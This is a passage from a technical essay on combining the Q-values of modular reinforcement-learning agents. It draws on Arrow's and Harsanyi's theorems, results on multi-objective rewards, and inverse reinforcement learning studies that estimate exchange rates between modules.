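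Simpkins and Isbell instead say that Arbi-Q relaxes non-dictatorship, if one thinks of the arbitrator as a special module, and that the other properties then still hold by Arrow's theorem. But the theorem shows only that the properties can't all hold together, which doesn't guarantee that the rest hold when one is relaxed. The other four do hold for a trained Arbi-Q agent with a fixed table and no random choices, because following one module's ranking in each state satisfies all of them. They may not all hold while the arbitrator is learning. For example, if FindFood's value for a third action rises until FindFood recommends it, the arbitrator's experience changes. The arbitrator may then hand control to AvoidWolf, which can reverse the order of the other two actions.

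### When not all Q-values can occur

The proof of Arrow's theorem also relies on universality, since it constructs whatever rankings it needs. Susan Hurley argued that this condition is out of place when combining moral values instead of people's preferences, because a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. A trained module is similar in that its Q-values in a given state are fixed. But Arrow's reason for the condition was that a procedure should be ready before anyone knows what people prefer. A designer who writes an arbitrator before choosing the modules likewise doesn't know what Q-values it will have to combine.

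Some tasks limit which rankings can occur. Suppose a car's actions are steering angles, from far left to far right. A module's preferences are single-peaked if it has a favourite angle and likes other angles less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting on pairs produces no cycles, and the median of the voters' favourites wins. If AvoidObstacle favours 20 degrees left, KeepLane straight ahead and FollowRoute 10 degrees right, the car goes straight ahead.

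With an even number of modules, the designer can add a fixed ranking that belongs to no module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a phantom voter. Two modules and a phantom that ranks straight ahead first would also give a clear result.

This arbitrator is scale-invariant and pairwise independent, and it has no dictator as long as the modules' favourite actions vary enough. It therefore avoids the impossibility result, but it uses only rankings and ignores how far apart the Q-values are. AvoidObstacle, for example, has one vote out of three whether it is steering around a paper bag or a child.

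Preferences also stop being single-peaked in some of the situations that matter most. If the obstacle is straight ahead, AvoidObstacle prefers both left and right to the angle between them:

| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvoidObstacle | Left | Right | Straight |
| KeepLane | Straight | Left | Right |
| FollowRoute | Right | Straight | Left |

Two of the three modules prefer left over right, two prefer right over straight, and two prefer straight over left, so majority voting again produces a cycle. The bunny's moves don't even lie along a line, since north, east, south and west form a circle.

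### Is the third action really irrelevant?

If an agent always has the same actions available, pairwise independence needs a better defence than the ones economists usually give. Arrow argued in 1963 that a society can observe preferences among available alternatives but not among unavailable ones. But in the example with x, y and z, all three actions are available, and the arbitrator can read every value from the modules' tables.

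The political scientist Gerry Mackie made a similar point about the American presidential election of 2000. It seems right that a comparison of Bush and Gore should ignore what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. Pairwise independence also requires the comparison to ignore what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising that so little has been said to justify the condition, given how long the theorem has been famous. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it "an unfortunate idea" and blames Arrow's adoption of it on the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy that accepts only claims that can be tested logically or empirically.

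For modules, the strongest reason to reject pairwise independence is that a third action can provide a scale for comparing the other two. AvoidWolf's values for two moves don't by themselves show whether the difference between them is large. If a third move leads straight to the wolf, the arbitrator can express that difference as a fraction of what is at stake for AvoidWolf in that state. This fraction doesn't depend on units, but pairwise independence prevents the arbitrator from using it.

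Learning also gives a reason, unrelated to voting, to want the condition. An agent usually takes the worst action in a state only during random exploration, so that action's Q-value is among the least reliable, yet range normalisation depends on it. In the earlier example, suppose the correct values of z are −0.4 for module 1 and −0.5 for module 2, so that the arbitrator should select x. If module 1 estimates −0.6 instead, the arbitrator selects y, so an error about an action that the agent should never take changes what it does. Similarly, giving the bunny a new move can disrupt choices that worked well before.

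These are reasons to choose a more stable yardstick rather than abandon yardsticks altogether. Dividing each module's Q-values by its average gap over all states, as in Section 5, would leave a single bad estimate with very little influence. This rule doesn't strictly satisfy pairwise independence, because the choice between x and y still depends on values elsewhere in the table. It now depends mostly on other states instead of other actions, which can matter, as the bunny's third state in Section 5 showed.

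## Whether ignoring scale loses something that matters

Suppose the bunny has only two moves, and FindFood gives a higher Q-value to one while AvoidWolf gives a higher Q-value to the other. A scale-invariant arbitrator that has only these four Q-values makes the same choice whether the move AvoidWolf rates lower would slightly reduce its reward or get the bunny killed. Whether this loses something that matters depends on whether an exchange rate between the modules exists, and on who can supply it.

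### Two modules and two actions

Treating the modules equally doesn't settle such a conflict. Suppose module 1 prefers x, module 2 prefers y, and the arbitrator picks x. If it treats the modules alike, it must also pick x when they swap preferences, so its choice depends on the actions' labels. An arbitrator that also treats the actions alike can't pick either.

A scale-invariant arbitrator needs a fixed tie-break, a coin flip, or information from outside the four Q-values. The coin may be biased, but its bias must be the same for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 1,000.

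### The cost of deciding each state separately

Now suppose the agent visits two such states equally often. In state A, module 1 gains 10 if its preferred action wins, and module 2 gains 1 if the other action wins. In state B the gains are reversed. Ignoring discounting, one visit to each state gives these expected totals:

| Who wins | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides in each state | 5.5 | 5.5 |
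| Module 1 in state A, module 2 in state B | 10 | 10 |
| Module 1 in both states | 11 | 0 |
| Module 2 in both states | 0 | 11 |

Both modules do better in the second row, where each yields when the other has more at stake. Each module's improvement is measured in its own units, so no exchange rate is needed. If module 2's rewards were 1,000 times larger, it would still do better in the second row, with 10,000 instead of 5,500.

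Two modules can often both do better than coin flips even when they have more at stake in the same state. Suppose module 2 gains 2 in state A and 1 in state B, while module 1 still gains 10 and 1. If module 1 wins state A with probability 0.6 and module 2 always wins state B, module 1 expects 6 and module 2 expects 1.8, compared with 5.5 and 1.5 from coin flips. Such a trade exists whenever the ratio of the gain in A to the gain in B differs between the modules. Changing a module's units doesn't affect its ratio, so a scale-invariant arbitrator can find these trades by normalising each module's gains over all states. The loss from 10 to 5.5 therefore comes from deciding each state separately, not from scale invariance.

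Choosing among the last three rows is harder, because each is better for one module than some other row. If one unit of module 1's reward is worth k units of module 2's, the second row has the largest total when k is between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of k may be enough to choose, as in Section 3.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument that any reasonable compromise uses such weights. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, responded to the economists who had rejected adding up people's utilities. Applied to modules, his theorem has three premises:

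- Each module ranks gambles by their expected value on its own scale.
- The arbitrator also ranks gambles by expected value, on a scale of its own.
- If every module is indifferent between two gambles, so is the arbitrator.

Mongin (1994) writes the conclusion as u = Σaᵢuᵢ + b, so the arbitrator's value u is a weighted sum of the modules' values uᵢ, plus a constant b.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive this with almost no mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose there are two modules, each with outcomes on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The arbitrator's scale runs from 0, when both modules get their worst outcomes, to 1, when both get their best. Let w be the arbitrator's value for giving module 1 its best outcome and module 2 its worst, and let v be the arbitrator's value for the reverse.

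An outcome worth 0.6 to module 1 and 0 to module 2 is as good for each module as a 60% chance of the outcome the arbitrator values at w, with 0 for both otherwise. The arbitrator must therefore value it at 0.6w. By the same reasoning, an outcome worth 0 to module 1 and 0.5 to module 2 has a value of 0.5v. Now compare two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 0.6 to module 1, 0.5 to module 2 | 0 to both |
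| Second gamble | 0.6 to module 1, 0 to module 2 | 0 to module 1, 0.5 to module 2 |

Both gambles have an expected value of 0.3 for module 1 and 0.25 for module 2, so the arbitrator must value them equally. If x is the arbitrator's value for giving the modules 0.6 and 0.5 together, the first gamble is worth x/2 and the second is worth (0.6w + 0.5v)/2, so x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine them. In the derivation, w and v come from the arbitrator's own values. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that, because units are arbitrary, one can choose scales with the weights already built in, so that the sum looks unweighted. Summed-Q arbitration has this form, with the weights contained in the reward scales rather than written in the code.

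Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with scale invariance because it concerns one fixed set of values. If someone multiplies module 1's rewards by ten, dividing its weight by ten keeps every choice the same. A conflict arises when one rule with fixed weights has to cover many possible sets of values. Mongin (2010) considers a version of the theorem that covers many sets. It uses one condition that makes differences in utility comparable between people, which scale invariance rules out, and another, anonymity, that makes the weights equal.

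Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics, a charge that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) examine. A common form of the objection is that the theorems add up numbers that represent preferences between gambles but may not measure well-being. This matters less for modules, because a Q-value is by definition an expected sum of rewards, and a module has no separate well-being for it to misrepresent.

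The premise about agreement is more doubtful, because it assumes that the modules predict the future correctly. Both of the delivery robot's Q-learning modules in Section 4 preferred driving to the junction, because each predicted a reward that only one of them could collect. There is no reason for an arbitrator to follow an agreement based on incompatible predictions. A designer might also reject the second premise out of fairness. A weighted sum never ranks a coin flip between two outcomes above both of them, so it can't favour the flip just for giving each module a chance.

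### When several rewards reduce to one

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite list of outcomes and allows every possible gamble between them. But a reinforcement learning agent can have infinitely many histories, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a similar result for this setting in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a rule ranks policies by several rewards, and some single reward produces the same ranking of all policies, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

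The proof represents each policy as a list of discounted counts of how often the agent takes each action in each state. A policy's return under any reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. By assumption, two policies that get equal returns from every module also get equal returns from the single reward. The possible lists of counts vary freely enough that this can happen only if the single reward's return is a weighted sum of the modules' returns.

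Many rules for combining rewards don't meet the condition. Skalse and Abate give four examples, which respond differently to a change of units:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Effect of multiplying one module's rewards by ten |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By the first module's return, then the second's in case of ties, and so on | None |
| MaxMin | By the lowest return that any module gets | May change the ranking |
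| MaxSat | By how many modules reach their thresholds | May change it unless the threshold changes too |
| ConSat | By the second module's return, once the first reaches a threshold | None for the second module; for the first, the threshold must change too |

They show that, except in special cases, no single reward can reproduce these rankings. LexMax is scale-invariant, but it gives the first module complete priority. If AvoidWolf comes first, the bunny would give up any number of meals for the smallest reduction in danger.

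The result also doesn't cover Nash bargaining, which multiplies gains instead of adding them. In the two-state example, with disagreement values of zero, the product of the gains is 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 for the coin flips, 100 for yielding, and 0 for letting one module win both states. A scale-invariant rule can therefore find the good compromise without being a weighted sum, though someone has to supply the disagreement values.

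Skalse and Abate also show why a designer can't make a module cautious by reshaping its reward. Suppose the designer prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which has an expected return of 5.5. Economists would model this preference with a utility function in which each additional unit of return adds less utility. But if two rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must be a positive affine transformation of the other. A reshaped reward therefore can't produce this kind of caution without changing the ranking of some histories.

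The results concern rankings of all policies, but an arbitrator may produce only one policy, so they don't show that every arbitrator contains a hidden list of weights. Skalse and Abate point out that any fixed policy that doesn't choose at random is optimal for some reward. That reward need have nothing to do with the modules, since it could simply reward the agent for following the policy.

An arbitrator designed without weights may still act as if it had them. If another policy could give one module more return without giving any other module less, the arbitrator is wasting return, as with the coin flips. Otherwise, its policy maximises a weighted sum of the modules' returns for some set of weights. This follows because mixing policies at random can produce any average of their returns, so the achievable returns form a convex set. In the two-state example, an arbitrator that reaches 10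 for each module acts as if k were between 0.1 and 10, and one that always favours module 1 acts as if k were above 10. Nash bargaining and LexMax don't fix the weights in advance, but the policies they choose still imply a range of weights for each task.

All of this assumes a shared discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite work by Pitis and colleagues showing that if the rewards in a sum have different discount factors, the best policy may change over time, so no single ordinary reward can always represent the goal.

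### Finding the exchange rate

If the designer already has a reward for the whole agent that is a weighted sum of the modules' rewards, they can find the weights with a few comparisons. In Section 3, for example, the bunny's score showed that AvoidWolf's enlarged rewards had to be divided by ten.

Without such a reward, the designer has to make the comparison directly. Harsanyi's argument suggests a way to do this with two options. The first gives FindFood its best outcome and AvoidWolf its worst. The second is a gamble that gives both modules their best outcomes or both their worst. If the designer is indifferent between the options when the chance of the good result is 5%, then w is 0.05 and v is 0.95, and AvoidWolf's full range of outcomes counts 19 times as much as FindFood's. The answer depends on which outcomes the designer treats as best and worst, so a new, worse outcome would require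 a new answer.

Dulberg and colleagues avoided the question by giving four bodily needs the same formula and the same target level, 5. Each module's reward was the reduction in its squared distance from the target, so raising a level from 1 to 2 earned 16 − 9 = 7, while raising it from 4 to 5 earned 1. The most urgent need therefore counted most. Summing across modules made sense because the designers had decided that equal shortages mattered equally, which is unlikely to be true of, say, oxygen and salt.

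The single network had a slightly different goal from the modules. For shortages of 3 and 4, the modules' squared distances add up to 25, but the single network's reward formula combines them into √(3⁴ + 4⁴) ≈ 18.4. Some of the difference in performance may come from this mismatch rather than from modularity.

#### Inferring it from behaviour

An observer can narrow down a competent agent's exchange rate by watching how it resolves conflicts. In the two states from Section 3, going left beside the wolf implies that k is below 7.5, and going right when the wolf is far away implies that k is above about 0.056. Every value in between explains these choices equally well, though observing the agent in more states narrows the range. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that inferring rewards from behaviour is ill-posed in general, because several reward functions can lead to the same best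 policy.

*Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2013) turns this idea into an algorithm. A simulated person walked along a path while collecting targets and avoiding obstacles, with a module for each task. The algorithm starts with each module's Q-values for a reward of 1 and assumes that the walker is more likely to take actions with a larger weighted sum of these values. It finds the weights, adding up to one, that best explain the observed steps. With three modules it needs 1,815 Q-values, while a single learner would need over 8 million.

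For nearly all the combinations of weights tested, the typical error was below 0.15. The estimates were much worse when the scene had fewer than about 20 objects, because the walker visited only a small share of each module's states. But the walker was a program built on the same modules and summing rule that the algorithm assumed, so the test shows only that the method can recover weights when its assumptions are true.

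The published formula also mistakenly multiplies together a separate choice probability for each module, as if each module chose its own action. If two modules favour opposite actions by one unit each, then at the standard setting the walker should take each action half the time, but the formula gives each a probability of about 20%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, used the correct joint formula and studied real people. Twenty-five students walked through a virtual room with instructions to follow a path and, in some trials, to avoid obstacles, collect targets or do both. The method estimated a reward and a discount factor for each module from each person's movements. Estimates from the trials with only obstacles or only targets closely matched those from the trials with both:

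| Relative reward | Combined from the simpler tasks | Estimated from the full task |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Obstacle | 0.415 | 0.422 |
| Path | 0.408 | 0.398 |

This is some evidence that exchange rates can carry over when modules appear in a new combination. But the rewards for things the instructions didn't mention were not stable, so the rates depended partly on the task and not just on the modules.

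The exchange rate also varied with distance, because each module had its own discount factor. With the average estimates, an obstacle one grid cell away counted about twice as much as a target at the same distance. At about seven cells, or 4 metres, the two counted equally.

Estimating the precise rewards improved the model's predictions only slightly in the full task. The model's predicted direction differed from the person's by 27.7 degrees on average, compared with 29.8 degrees for a simpler version that estimated the discount factors but gave every relevant module a reward of the same size. In two of the other three tasks, the versions were practically tied. Equal weights may therefore be adequate for much of ordinary walking, but an average over many steps is weak evidence about the rare conflicts where a wrong weight would have serious consequences.

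#### Dividing up a global reward

A final possibility is for the modules to learn their rewards from one shared signal. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, gave every active module only the total reward and the sum of the modules' current estimates. Each module subtracts the other modules' estimates from the total and moves its own estimate towards the remainder:

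r̂ᵢ ← (1 − β)r̂ᵢ + β(G − Σⱼ≠ᵢ r̂ⱼ)

Here r̂ᵢ is module i's estimate of its own reward, G is the total and β is a learning rate. Suppose two modules estimate 0.2 and 0.5, the total is 1.1 and β is 0.1. The estimates rise to 0.24 and 0.54. Their sum moves closer to 1.1, but the difference between them will stay at 0.3 as long as the two modules always work together. The method therefore requires different combinations of modules at different times.

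Rothkopf and Ballard tested it on a 5 by 5 grid with three food sources and a predator, which they drew each time from a pool of 15 foods and 5 predators. The estimates approached the true rewards at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2 but did not converge during the simulation at a rate of 0.5. In a walking task, the modules learned rewards of 4 for a piece of litter, 1 for avoiding an obstacle and 0.8 for staying on the walkway.

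They warn that when the combinations don't vary enough, a constant error c in a module's reward shifts its values by c/(1 − γ) and corrupts the sum. But a constant shift is harmless under summing, as Section 1 showed. The more serious problem is that errors in dividing the total may vary from state to state, and the modules have to relearn their rewards in each new combination.

The method recovers an exchange rate that is already in the global reward. It also replaces the modules' own rewards, so a FindFood module written by someone else would keep its state description but have to relearn the value of a meal. The benefit is that all the modules end up using the same unit.

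### Inflated rewards

An arbitrator that responds to scale can also give control to the wrong module. Suppose TidyFur favors one move by 0.01 and AvoidWolf favors the other by 1.35. If someone multiplies TidyFur's rewards by more than 135, summing selects TidyFur's move. As the multiplier grows, summing comes to behave like LexMax with TidyFur first, so TidyFur decides the move in every state where it has a preference and the other modules only break ties.

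Rothkopf and Ballard's simulated walker shows the effects of such an imbalance. With weights of 0.5 for targets, 0.3 for obstacles and 0.2 for the path, it handled all three tasks. It left the path and walked through obstacles when only targets counted, and wandered into the corners when only obstacles did.

One module may have larger rewards than another only because its programmer habitually uses 100 instead of 1. The difference may also be deliberate. If programmers benefit when the agent follows their modules, each has a reason to use larger rewards than the others, and summing Q-values doesn't limit how large those rewards can be. Capping rewards at 1 per step only partly solves this, because a programmer can still raise the largest possible Q-value from 10 to 100 by changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99.

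An arbitrator can't distinguish a module with inflated rewards from one with a real emergency using Q-values alone. Scale invariance stops a module from gaining influence by multiplying its rewards, but it also ignores real differences in importance between modules. It doesn't prevent gains from duplication, because submitting the same module under two names doubles its influence under any rule that adds up the modules' values, normalised or not.

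Normalising over all states can at least leave a module worse off for exaggerating. Suppose module 2 in the two-state example reports a gain of 100 in state A instead of 1, and still reports 10 in state B. After dividing by each module's average gain, the two modules tie in both states, and a coin flip settles each tie. Module 2's expected true gain is then 5.5, compared with 10 if it had reported accurately.
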